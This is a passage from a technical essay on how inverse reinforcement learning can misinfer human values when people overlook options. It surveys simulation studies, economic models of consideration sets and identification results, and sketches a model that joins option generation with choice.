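$$\hat u(a) = u(a) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,\hat V(a) + \text{constant}$$

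The learner adds a share of an option's usual value to its value in the present situation. If the two values agree, the learner ranks the options correctly but exaggerates how strongly the person feels, while if they disagree, it can get the ranking wrong.

Suppose a host is cooking for a vegetarian. Steak has a cached value of 3 but is worth 0 tonight, while lentil curry has a cached value of 1 but is worth 2. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal to 1, the learner assigns 3 to each and infers that the host doesn't mind which one a vegetarian gets. If the learner later had to plan the meal, it could serve the steak. The host in this example really would serve steak as often as curry, which makes them far less careful than the people in the dental-surgery study. Errors of this kind are probably more common when both dishes are acceptable, because the host keeps choosing the familiar one and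 the learner infers a strong preference for it.

Research on memory limits leads to a similar term. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, the best policy for someone with limited capacity to tailor actions to situations is proportional to $\exp[\beta Q(s,a) + \log P^*(a)]$. $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $P^*(a)$ is how often the person takes that action across all situations. The less capacity the person has, the smaller $\beta$ is and the more the habitual term, $\log P^*(a)$, dominates.

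Liu and Gershman tested this with a task in which the experimenters knew the rewards. Participants saw one of six pictures and pressed one of seven keys. Each picture had its own best key, and the seventh key earned a small reward whatever the picture. When the deadline fell from 2 seconds to 1 second to half a second, people pressed the safe key more often and earned less. A learner that watched only the fastest trials, and assumed that people had weighed all seven keys, would overestimate how much they valued the safe one. (The participants knew that all the keys existed, so this shows the effect of habit under pressure and not of overlooking an option.)

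### Good predictions and bad decisions

The biased values fit the data perfectly. In the example with A and B, the learner predicts that the person will choose A 77% of the time, and the person does. Testing the learner on further choices of the same kind won't expose the error as long as $q$ stays the same.

The error appears when something changes which options come to mind. When a menu shows this person both options, they choose B 73% of the time, while the learner expects 23%. Steinhardt points out in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that a wrong model can predict well in the settings it was fitted to and badly in very different ones, however much data there is. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is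 right 99% of the time. Another mistake they list is believing that an agent could have taken an action when it could not. The learner may then infer that the agent places a high value on *not* taking that action.

An AI system that acts for people makes such a change all the time, because it can search through options that would never have occurred to them. Suppose that option C is better than A by 5 units but comes up in only one draw in a thousand. At $\beta = 1$ the bias against C relative to A is the logarithm of 900, or 6.8, so the learner infers that C is worse than A by 1.8 and avoids it. If C never comes up, no finite value is low enough to explain its absence. The learner therefore most undervalues the options that people are least likely to think of, which are the ones where an assistant could help most.

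A wrong option set can also distort the values inferred for options that people do consider, because reward functions usually score features such as price or speed rather than each option separately. Suppose someone always drives to see their parents because the night train, which is slower and much cheaper, never crosses their mind. A learner that assumes they considered the train can infer that they care a great deal about speed and little about money. If asked to book them a flight, it would then pick the fastest and most expensive one, even though they compare air fares carefully.

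One advantage of relying on features is that the learner may fail to fit the behaviour, which gives some warning that its model is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues fitted ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to simulated drivers who failed to notice some objects on the road. They gave it the true reward function and let it add extra rewards and adjust how random and short-sighted the driver was. The original driver went over two ice patches about equally often, but the driver in the best-fitting model drove over the first and largely avoided the second. Someone who compared the two in detail would notice that the model was wrong, though not necessarily why.

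Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in contrived cases, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But they also find a limit on the error when a smoothness condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most a constant times the divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, so improving the model would reliably lower the limit.

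That is encouraging only if the divergence is small to begin with, and the divergence from overlooking an option depends on how good the option is. Suppose a person never thinks of some option but otherwise behaves as the model predicts. The divergence is about 0.1 if the model gave that option a 10% chance of being chosen, and 4.6 if the option is so good that the model gave it a 99% chance. Hong and colleagues derived their bound for people with false beliefs about their surroundings and for short-sighted people, not for people who overlook options. They also point out that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one, so even a small error in the reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour somewhere new.

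*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a proof by Skalse and Abate that a learner which assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can tolerate no error in that assumption, whereas one that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can tolerate a fairly wide range of specific errors. The $\log q$ bias can't in general be one of these, because it can reverse the order of two options. A record can also leave out information that the person had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. It calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. One intended use is healthcare, where a doctor's good decision can look poor because the data omit something the doctor saw. A learner that ignores option generation makes the opposite error,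 because it assumes the person saw options that they didn't.

### Five ways for the sets to differ

The drawing model assumes that the learner's list is complete and the person's is not. Freedman and colleagues examined the mismatch more generally in 2020, in what seems to be the first study devoted to it. They sorted mismatches by whether the person considered the best option in the two sets combined, and by whether the assumed option set is smaller than the consideration set, larger than it, or partly overlapping with it.

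They then simulated each class in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, in which a traveller crosses from one corner to the opposite corner. Some squares contain lava, each step carries a penalty, and reaching the goal is worth 2 points. The researchers collected every route that would be best under at least one candidate reward function, and drew the consideration set and the assumed option set at random from this collection. The simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set. The robot inferred how much the person minded lava and long journeys, then planned its own route. *Regret* is how much less true reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the person's real consideration set. There were 24 trials for each class.

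| Class | Did the person consider the best option? | Assumed option set | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Smaller than the consideration set | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Larger than the consideration set | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Partly overlapping | Too confident | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Larger than the consideration set | Not confident enough | 0.23 |
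| B3 | No | Partly overlapping | No clear tendency | 2.06 |

(There is no B1, because an assumed set that lies inside the consideration set can't contain anything the person missed.)

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set usually made no difference to the route the robot took. Regret can be negative because a wrong set sometimes makes the robot more confident in something true. In class A2, for instance, the robot assumes the person rejected some extra routes that the person never saw. The person would have rejected them anyway, so the inference does no harm.

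Class B3 stands out, with a worst case of 24.7. Its average is unreliable because that single trial accounts for half of it and the standard error is about 1.3. The simulations do establish that disasters are possible in this class, and Freedman and colleagues show how one can happen. In their example, the person has thought of two bad routes and demonstrates the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set leaves out the route the person rejected and contains several short, safe routes the person never thought of. The demonstrated route is the longest in the robot's set and has the most lava, so the robot concludes that the person likes both lava and long journeys. If the robot's set had included the rejected route, the robot would still have been wrong about long journeys but would have learned that the person dislikes lava.

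### When the errors cancel

Freedman and colleagues also proved that expected regret is zero under certain conditions. The consideration set and the assumed option set must come from a symmetric distribution, so that any pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. The person must choose the same option whichever of the two sets they have. The robot must start from the correct prior over reward functions, update it by the usual formula, and act to maximise expected reward.

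To prove this, suppose $X$ is the true set and a robot that assumes $Y$ does worse by some amount than one that assumes $X$. If we swap the sets so that $Y$ is the true one, the person's choice stays the same, so both robots see the same evidence and behave as before. The robot that assumes $X$ still does better by the same amount, even though its assumption is now wrong. Each pairing of true and assumed sets is as likely as its reverse, so the gains and losses cancel. This is why the figures for A1 and A2 are exact opposites.

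The way people think of options breaks both conditions. People usually consider far fewer options than a standard learner assumes, and hardly ever more, so the mismatch is lopsided. They also choose differently when they can see more options, as Zhang and colleagues found with fast food. Even where the theorem applies, the average can be zero while half the people involved are seriously harmed and the rest benefit undeservedly.

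When a learner assumes that people considered every feasible option, human choices fall mainly into classes A2 and B2. A chess master who thinks of three moves, including the best one, belongs in A2, and a club player who misses the winning move belongs in B2. The harm the learner does then depends on how often people miss an option better than the one they chose.

One of Freedman and colleagues' cases uses a plausible human bias instead of random option sets. In a fifth grid, the person considers only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean the place where one stops. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so its set also contains a route that never reaches the goal and avoids the lava altogether. The person demonstrates a long route through some lava, and the robot assumes that they considered the lava-free route and rejected it. The absence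 of that single route from the person's set leads to a regret of 0.666, nearly three times the average for class B2. This is one grid, designed to illustrate the problem, so the figure is weak evidence of how large such errors usually are.

Class B3 occurs only when the person considered something that the learner left out. This could easily happen if designers give the learner a tidy list. Suppose a tired parent can think only of toast and dry cereal for dinner, and makes toast. If the learner's list has toast and nineteen proper dinners but no cereal, toast is the worst option on it, and the parent seems to want a bad dinner. Listing everything feasible wouldn't entirely solve this, since people also consider impossible things, like the visit to the closed museum.

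The simulations may also understate the harm because each trial used a single demonstration, which left the robot quite uncertain. Repeated demonstrations would make it more confident in its mistaken inference, as they did for the robot in the peanut example.

### Whether to assume too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues tentatively recommend assuming a large option set, because this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the dangerous class B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small one. They work on robot arms for people with disabilities, who often can't steer the arm as they want. Someone trying to keep a cup of coffee upright may be unable to avoid spilling three-quarters of it. A robot that assumes this person could have made any movement will infer that they wanted to spill coffee.

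The argument assumes that the person always demonstrates the best movement they can, and that the robot's assumed set of movements includes the demonstration and either lies wholly inside the true set or wholly contains it. The robot keeps only the reward functions under which the demonstration is the best choice in its set. Adding options can therefore rule out more reward functions but never bring any back. If the robot's set is too large, it may contain a movement better than anything the person could do. The robot then rules out the true reward function and can end up certain of a false one. If its set is too small, the worst that can happen is that it contains only the demonstration. Every reward function then explains the demonstration equally well, and the robot learns nothing.

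The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Freedman and colleagues were comparing averages over random sets, and their main reason for wanting a large set was to avoid class B3. That class can't arise in Jonnavittula and Losey's proof, which excludes sets that partly overlap. Among the classes that the proof does cover, the simulations point the same way: mean regret was 0.04 when the assumed set was too small, and 0.23 when it was too large and the person had missed the best option. (With 24 trials in each class, that difference could be due to chance.)

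The advice to assume a large set has a more serious problem, because adding options to the learner's list doesn't make people think of them. A case belongs in class A only if nothing in either set beats what the person considered, so each option the designers add could move the case to class B. This matters less in a simulation where both sets come from the same small collection of routes. In a kitchen or a career, the learner could add thousands of possibilities, and some would almost certainly be better than what the person thought of.

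The studies disagree about confidence. In Jonnavittula and Losey's proof, an oversized set makes the robot too confident, while in Freedman and colleagues' simulations it tended to make the robot not confident enough. Randomness in the person's choices may explain the difference. The robot in the peanut example became 88% confident when its set held both packs. If it adds a near-copy of the flashy pack, its confidence falls to 81%, because even a shopper who cares about packaging would now often have picked the copy. A person who never makes mistakes always picks the best option, so extra options can't weaken the evidence in this way.

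Jonnavittula and Losey also considered having the robot wait until the person had demonstrated everything they could do. This would take too long, because people demonstrate only what they want. If somebody can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and $\beta$ is 5, the chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Options that people consider and reject are just as hard to observe, so a learner can't discover a consideration set just by watching for longer.

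The researchers instead build a small set of options around what the person did. The robot takes each demonstration and generates versions that are noisier, need fewer joystick commands, or hold the commands steadier. It assumes the person could have made those movements but preferred not to. Because these versions spill even more coffee, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. In a study with ten students and three tasks, this method recovered the intended reward more accurately than assuming people could do anything or comparing demonstrations only with noisy copies. The researchers had made the tasks impossible to demonstrate properly, so the conditions favoured a method designed for such limits.

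This method is harder to apply to options that never came to mind. A clumsier version of a movement is a safe guess at what somebody could have done instead, but there is no similar way to get from the dinner a person cooked to the three others they thought of.

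## What choice data can reveal when the consideration set is unknown

A learner that can't see which options came to mind could try to infer them from the person's choices. Whether this can succeed depends on *identification*, that is, on whether the available data could, in principle, single out one explanation from its rivals. If two explanations predict exactly the same choices, more choices of the same kind won't distinguish them.

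"Disliked it" and "never thought of it" are competing explanations of this sort for why someone didn't choose an option. A person who draws many candidates at random and chooses A over B 77% of the time may like A better, or may like B better but think of A much more often. If $\beta$ is 1, they could like B better by 5 units and still choose this way, provided A comes to mind about 500 times as often.

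Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, note that any choice can be explained by saying the person ignored every other option, so any preference fits any behaviour. Choices that all follow a single ranking don't resolve this, because the person may have compared every option each time or noticed only the one they took. Starting from a 1960 remark by the economists Block and Marschak, Caplin (2016) observes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data mix up what people like with what they perceive.

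### Any values can fit any behaviour

The problem goes well beyond overlooked options. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, everything that turns values into actions, including biases and forgetfulness. The person's behaviour is then $p(R)$. They ask whether a learner that knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could recover $p$ and $R$ separately.

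Choices alone can't reveal what a person values if we don't know which options they considered. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner, meaning a way of turning rewards into actions, that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. A person who only ever thinks of the action they are about to take would have a planner of this kind. A learner that can't rule out any reward function also can't safely act on the person's behalf. Whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any course of action could incur.

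Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations are almost that short:

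- the person values nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour regardless;
- the person values doing exactly what they do in each situation, and plans perfectly;
- the person values *not* doing what they do, and always picks the worst action.

A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it. Their whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

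They also prove that if a reward function and a planner explain the behaviour, so does the opposite reward function with a planner that reverses that reward function. This holds even when the sensible explanation is short. For example, we would say that a club chess player wants to win and overlooks some good moves. But the player could instead want to lose and choose moves exactly as someone who wanted to win would. The program for the second explanation only adds a couple of minus signs to the first, so simplicity can hardly distinguish them.

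Nobody believes the second explanation, and people usually agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would let a learner infer the rest from data.

Even if we assume that a person plans fully rationally, their behaviour leaves some ambiguity about what they value. Rawat and Rust point out that under the Boltzmann formula a learner can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This fits the behaviour perfectly but can still be wrong, because it mixes what the person enjoys now with what they expect to gain later. Economists often solve this problem by finding an action whose reward they know. For example, someone who gives up on a serialised novel gets nothing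 more from it, so researchers can set the reward for quitting to zero and measure the reward for reading on against it. Observing the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can also resolve the ambiguity. But both methods take the set of available actions as given, and neither shows whether the person thought of them all.

### Take an option away

Economists have looked for assumptions about attention that are weak enough to be believable but still allow some inference. Masatlioglu and colleagues make just one. Let $\Gamma(S)$ be the consideration set of somebody who faces the available options $S$. They assume that

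$$\Gamma(S) = \Gamma(S \setminus x) \quad \text{whenever } x \notin \Gamma(S),$$

where $S \setminus x$ means $S$ without option $x$. In words, if a person isn't considering an option, taking it away doesn't change what they consider. This holds for somebody who has no idea that the option exists. It also holds for somebody who looks only at the first page of search results or the three cheapest suppliers.

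If removing an option that a person had not considered leaves their consideration set unchanged, some seemingly inconsistent choices can reveal both what they considered and what they prefer. Suppose a diner orders fish when the restaurant has fish, steak and pasta, but orders steak when the pasta runs out. If the diner had not considered pasta, they would have chosen from the same set both times and ordered fish again. They must therefore have considered pasta, and since they ordered fish when both were available, they prefer fish to pasta.

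Masatlioglu and colleagues use a supermarket example to show how much this can reveal. A shopper ranks four products T, X, Z and Y, from best to worst, but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts Y and Z there whenever it has them. X and Y are too bulky to share an aisle, and T goes there only if space is left. With everything in stock, the shopper buys Z. When Y sells out, X takes its place and the shopper buys X. When Z sells out too, T moves into the first aisle and the shopper buys T.

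The first switch shows that the shopper prefers Z to Y, and the second that they prefer X to Z. The learner can conclude that the shopper prefers X to Y, even though the shopper never buys X while Y is in stock. A rule that ignored attention and used only the choices would rank Y above X.

However, the learner never finds out that T is the shopper's favourite. Whenever the shopper buys T, removing another product doesn't change the choice, and the learner draws no conclusion when the choice stays the same. This rule prevents false conclusions, but it can also cause the learner to miss the most important fact about what somebody wants.

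The assumption that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change which other options a person notices can also fail. If a crowded shelf makes products hard to spot, removing one the shopper hadn't noticed may help them notice another. An out-of-stock sign may remind a shopper of the missing item and similar ones.

### A fixed chance of noticing each option

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, get much more out of the data by assuming more. In their model, each option $a$ has its own fixed probability $q(a)$ of coming to the person's attention, whatever else is available and whatever else they notice. (Unlike in the model of random draws, these probabilities needn't add up to 1.) The person takes the best option they notice, or takes nothing if they notice nothing. To choose $a$, they have to notice it and miss everything better, so

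$$P(a, S) = q(a) \prod_{b \in S,\; b \succ a} \bigl(1 - q(b)\bigr),$$

where $b \succ a$ means that the person prefers $b$ to $a$, and the product runs over all the available options that are better than $a$.

Suppose someone prefers X to Y but notices X only 30% of the time and Y 90% of the time. They choose X whenever they notice it. They choose Y when they notice Y but not X, which happens with probability $0.9 \times 0.7$, or 63%. The table shows what happens when one of the options is unavailable.

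| Available | Chooses X | Chooses Y | Chooses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Y only | – | 90% | 10% |
| X only | 30% | – | 70% |

The rows together show that the person prefers X, although the first row alone suggests a preference for Y. Removing X raises Y from 63% to 90%, so X had been taking choices from Y. Removing Y leaves X at 30%, so Y had taken none from X. The first row would also fit someone who prefers Y and notices Y 63% of the time and X 81% of the time, but for that person, removing X would leave Y at 63% and removing Y would raise X to 81%.

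A learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice from the full set would also detect that its model didn't fit the data. In that model, removing an option raises the probabilities of all the others in proportion, so X should have risen from 30% to 81%. But the result is this clear only if the person always chooses the best option they notice. If people also make random errors, removing Y would raise X a little, and the learner would have to compare the sizes of the two effects.

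With three options, the learner can even estimate how often a person notices X without knowing their preferences. Write $P(\varnothing, \{X, Y\})$ for the probability of choosing nothing when X and Y are available. Choosing nothing means missing both, so this probability is $(1 - q(X))(1 - q(Y))$. Combining three such pairs gives

$$q(X) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{P(\varnothing, \{X,Y\})\; P(\varnothing, \{X,Z\})}{P(\varnothing, \{Y,Z\})}}.$$

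If the person notices Z half the time, the three probabilities are 0.07, 0.35 and 0.05. The square root is then 0.7, and the formula correctly returns 0.3.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that, in their model, data of this kind determine both the preferences and the probabilities uniquely. They also point out that if the chance of noticing an option can vary freely with what else is available, any preference ranking fits any data in which every option has some chance of being chosen. They defend the assumption of a fixed chance by citing research on consumer brands that found little connection between considering one brand and considering another. The assumption is harder to defend for options that people recall by association, as when McDonald's makes them think of Burger King.

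The possibility of choosing nothing matters just as much. Suppose the person instead keeps looking until they notice something, roughly like someone who has to eat dinner tonight. With only X and Y available, they choose X 32% of the time and Y 68% of the time. If either is removed, they always choose the other, whichever they prefer, so the data are consistent with a preference for either one.

*The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences from stated preference* examines surveys in which people choose between hypothetical products and can decline them all. Some of those who decline have in mind a real product that the researchers left off the list, and ignoring it can noticeably bias estimates of how much people would gain from the products on offer. To apply the proposed correction, researchers need a list of the real products, but they don't need to know which one each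 person had in mind.

Manzini and Mariotti point out in their closing remarks that the same formula describes a person who notices every option but is only sometimes in the mood for each. On this reading, 0.3 is how often they feel like having X, and the rest of the time they would rather have nothing than X. This is the most awkward point for reward inference, because choice data cannot distinguish this person from one who overlooks X. Their reactions to a waiter's mistake could. If they order Y and the waiter brings X, the person who overlooked X is pleased, while the person who wasn't in the mood for it is annoyed. The uniqueness proof therefore separates preference from attention only if we assume that attention is what varies.

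### Advertising and prices in place of removals

Shops rarely remove products at random, so economists studying real markets look for other things that change what people consider. Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, used a model in which advertising affects which computers a buyer knows about, and the buyer chooses among those. Goeree estimated that manufacturers charged 19% more than it cost them to make a computer. The estimated markup was only about a quarter of that in a model where every buyer knew every computer, because that model overstated how sensitive buyers were to price. The approach works only to the extent that advertising tells people a computer exists without also making them like it more.

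Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, used price changes to infer whether people consider all their options. Imagine two insurance plans, A and B, and customers who compare both. If A's price rises by a dollar, some customers switch to B, and if B's price rises by a dollar instead, about the same number switch to A. The numbers match because both depend on how many people are close to indifferent between the plans. Now suppose most people are already with A and look around only when A gets more expensive. A rise in A's price sends them to B, but most of them never see a change in B's price. The two responses then differ, and the size of the difference shows how strongly price affects attention.

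This test can't detect inattention that never varies. If 80% of customers ignore B whatever either plan costs, both responses shrink in the same proportion and still match. Similarly, the learner would find no asymmetry in the choices of the peanut shopper, who misses the dull pack whatever it costs. Working out how many people consider each plan therefore requires further assumptions.

Information can also change the attention that researchers are trying to account for. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) ran an experiment in which the researcher set the value of each attribute of an option and so knew what participants ought to want. Participants reacted much more to some attributes than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable attribute greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value. A researcher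 who treated such a reaction as a measure of preference could badly misjudge what people want. The experiment tested attributes, not whole options, but an advertisement could easily both inform people about an option and draw their attention to it.

### When people's options depend on their tastes

The methods so far compare choices from different sets of options, which is safe if the same sort of people face each set. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example where they don't. A quarter of people are cat people and the rest are dog people. Everyone picks their favourite animal three-quarters of the time and the other one the rest of the time, and never picks a fish. But cat people mostly choose between a cat and a dog, while dog people are mostly offered a fish as well.

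A researcher who doesn't know which kind of person made each choice will find that 50% of people choose a dog when there are no fish and 70% when there are, so fish seem to make dogs more attractive. If everyone faced the same options, 62.5% would choose a dog whether or not there were fish. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this kind of confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if each person follows the Boltzmann formula exactly. The other methods rely on the effects of removing an option, and confounding can imitate those effects.

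They found signs of the problem in two well-known surveys of how people in San Francisco travel to work and to the shops. Researchers had often used these data to show that the presence of one option changes the appeal of another. Allowing for such effects improved the fit of a simple model by 85 points of log-likelihood for work journeys and 96 for shopping trips. In a model that also accounted for each traveller's circumstances, the improvements were only 20 and 29, small enough to be due to chance ($p = 0.08$ and $p = 0.36$). The apparent effects probably came from how the people who prepared the data had assigned options to each traveller. For example, they counted walking as an option only for journeys under four miles, and driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household.

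When researchers know what determined each person's options, they can correct for it. Tomlinson and colleagues did this with hotel bookings from Expedia, a travel website that chooses which hotels to show. They weighted each booking by the inverse of the chance that such a customer would see such a set of hotels. This gives unusual pairings of customer and hotels more weight, so that the data resemble what Expedia would have collected by assigning hotels at random. After this correction, high prices appeared to put customers off much less. This makes sense if Expedia mostly shows people hotels that suit them, since they can then take the cheapest. There was no experiment with randomly chosen hotels to check the corrected figures against.

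The correction is much harder to apply to options that people think of for themselves. Tomlinson and colleagues already doubt that facts such as age and gender could explain the sets that people assemble by browsing an online shop, and a person's thoughts are at least as hard to predict. The weighting also works only if every set has some chance of arising for every kind of person. If night trains never occur to a certain kind of traveller, the data will contain no cases where such a traveller considered one, so there will be none to give extra weight to.

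### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner that can't single out one reward function could keep all those that remain plausible. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this with several people who each fall short of the best behaviour in their own way. For each person $k$, the learner needs a number $\epsilon_k$, which says how far short that person might fall. It keeps a reward function $r$ only if

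$$V^*(r) - V_k(r) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every person } k,$$

where $V^*(r)$ is the best score that anyone could get under $r$, and $V_k(r)$ is the score of person $k$'s actual behaviour. Each new person can only shrink the set of surviving reward functions.

One experiment comes close to the problem of overlooked options. Simulated travellers cross a grid of 20 by 20 squares that contains 20 portals, each of which jumps to another square. Every traveller knows about one portal and behaves as if the other 19 weren't there. From the reward functions that hadn't been ruled out, the researchers picked the one that most favoured the travellers over a baseline. They then measured the error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of a perfect score under that reward function. The error was 0.389 with one traveller and 0.043 with 20, who between them knew every portal. A standard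 method based on Boltzmann-rational choice had an error of 0.564 with one traveller and 0.550 with 20, because it counted most travellers' ignoring a portal as evidence that the portal wasn't worth using.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems. Each of five demonstrators could correctly use only one of five tools, such as addition. The inferred values ranked the best answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The standard method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

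These results are encouraging, but the method relies on knowing $\epsilon_k$. In the peanut example, a shopper who cares about value for money loses 2 points by buying the flashy pack. A learner that sets $\epsilon_k$ to 2 or more keeps both hypotheses about the shopper, but one that sets it lower rules out the true hypothesis. Choosing correctly requires knowing how many points the shopper can lose by overlooking options, which is much of what the learner is meant to infer. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a high number and lowering it while checking how well the results hold up on other data. Those checks are of limited use if the other data come from people who overlook the same options.

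A set of reward functions is still useful when they all lead to the same predictions about what matters. Rawat and Rust describe work showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data. A learner could act confidently on those predictions and hold back on the rest.

### When nobody sets the menu

When people come up with their own options, no experimenter varies what is available, but availability sometimes changes anyway, as when a restaurant closes or a shop runs out of rice. If somebody's other choices change as a result, they had probably been considering the missing option. This inference relies on Masatlioglu and colleagues' fairly believable assumption that losing an option you weren't considering doesn't affect which options you do consider. However, people can go on thinking of a restaurant after it has closed, and only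 discover the closure when they try to book.

Manzini and Mariotti let $q$ differ between options for any reason, so their model allows good options to come to mind more readily. Their assumption that each option's $q$ is fixed is harder to defend, because people often stop thinking once they have found something good enough, as Nelle and Cushman observed in the months task. Suppose a cook nearly always thinks of pasta first and settles for it. The cook would enjoy risotto more, but thinks of it only when there is no pasta in the house. Removing pasta makes the cook choose risotto much more often, while removing risotto changes almost nothing. Under the model of Manzini and Mariotti, this pattern implies that the cook prefers pasta, which is false. The weaker assumption avoids this error, but only because it leads to no conclusion about which dish the cook prefers.

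An open-ended set of options creates a different difficulty. The uniqueness proof requires the person to choose every option at least occasionally, and the learner must know what the options are before it can observe choices made without them. A dish that the cook has never made meets neither condition. Its absence from the shops or a fall in its price would not change what the cook makes, whether the cook dislikes the dish or has never thought of it, so the learner cannot tell which is true.

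Other people's choices may help, as the travellers' did. If some cooks who seem to have similar tastes make the dish often, the learner has some reason to suspect that this cook has overlooked it. But the travellers succeeded because each knew a different portal, whereas people tend to have similar first ideas about real problems. When hardly anyone thinks of a solution, even a very large collection of choices provides little evidence of whether people dislike it or have overlooked it, and the learner may have to mention it to somebody and see how they react.

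## Building option generation into reward inference

A learner could allow for overlooked options by replacing the standard formula's single step with two. First some options come to mind, and then the person picks one of them. Psychologists have tested most parts of such a model separately. The model below combines those parts, and nobody seems to have built or tested it as a whole.

### A generator and a selection rule

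The *generator* is the part of the model that gives each option its generation probability, $q$. The experiments suggest five influences on $q$, which a simple generator could multiply together:

$$q_w(a \mid x) \propto F(a)^{w_1}\, G(a)^{w_2}\, \exp\bigl[w_3 \hat V(a) - w_4 M(a) + w_5 C(a, x)\bigr]$$

$F(a)$ is how common the option is, $G(a)$ is how close it comes to people's shared ideal, and $\hat V(a)$ is its cached value for this person. $M(a)$ runs from 0 for a permissible action to 1 for a clearly immoral one. $C(a, x)$ measures how closely the option's meaning matches the cues in situation $x$. For example, soup matches the cue "soft food". The weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ set the strength of each influence, and the learner scales the results so that they add up to 1 across all options.

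If all five weights are 0, every option is equally likely to come to mind. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are 1 and the others are 0, the formula reduces to the product rule from the flubbing experiment, without its small constant. If only $w_3$ is nonzero, cached value alone determines what comes to mind.

The person then draws $K$ candidates from the generator, ignores repeats and picks one by Boltzmann-rational choice. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this model than for others.

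| Part of the model | Evidence from people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency times ideal | First thoughts about an invented hobby | One answer per person, and nothing to decide |
| Cached value | Dinners and months of the year | The effect is large in one task and small in the other |
| Permissibility | Hurried judgements of what is possible | The researchers supplied the actions |
| Cues in the situation | Zoo animals, and recall of shops and foods | Familiar categories only |
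| Choice by value among the options considered | Dinners, months, and choices with and without a menu | Mostly group averages |

People have often enjoyed the things that others consider ideal, so the learner may not be able to tell from one person's choices whether $G$ or $\hat V$ brought an option to mind. This matters little if the learner only needs $q$.

Cached value is harder to handle, because it depends on the reward function that the learner is trying to infer. The learner could ask people how much they generally like each option and treat their ratings as fixed. Or it could calculate $\hat V$ from each candidate reward function, by averaging the option's reward over the situations the person usually faces. Calculating $\hat V$ uses more of the evidence, because the learner can then count someone's thinking of steak at all as a sign that they like it.

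### Inferring the reward and the generator together

The learner sees the choice but not the consideration set, so it has to add up the probability of the choice over every set $S$ that contains the chosen option:

$$P(a \mid r, w, x) = \sum_{S \ni a} P_w(S \mid x)\, \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(a, x))}{\sum_{b \in S} \exp(\beta\, r(b, x))}$$

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of sum, but with values they had already measured, whereas here the reward function $r$ is unknown. The learner infers it jointly with the generator's weights:

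$$P(r, w \mid D, E) \propto P(r)\, P(w)\, P(E \mid r, w) \prod_t P(a_t \mid r, w, x_t)$$

$D$ is the record of choices $a_t$ in situations $x_t$, and $E$ is separate evidence about which options come to mind, such as lists people wrote from memory. Without $E$, many combinations of reward and generator usually fit the same choices.

The sum is far too long to calculate exactly. A thousand options make more than 8 trillion different sets of five. Simulating sets at random is possible but wasteful, because an option with a $q$ of 0.001 would turn up in only about 4 of every 1,000 sets of four draws. The learner can avoid the waste by starting each simulated set with the option that the person chose:

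$$P(a) = K\, q(a)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h(S)}{m}\right]$$

Here $S$ contains $a$ and whatever the other $K - 1$ draws produce, $h(S)$ is the chance of picking $a$ from $S$, and $m$ is the number of times $a$ came up. Dividing by $m$ stops the learner from counting a set twice when $a$ came up twice. The whole procedure is then:

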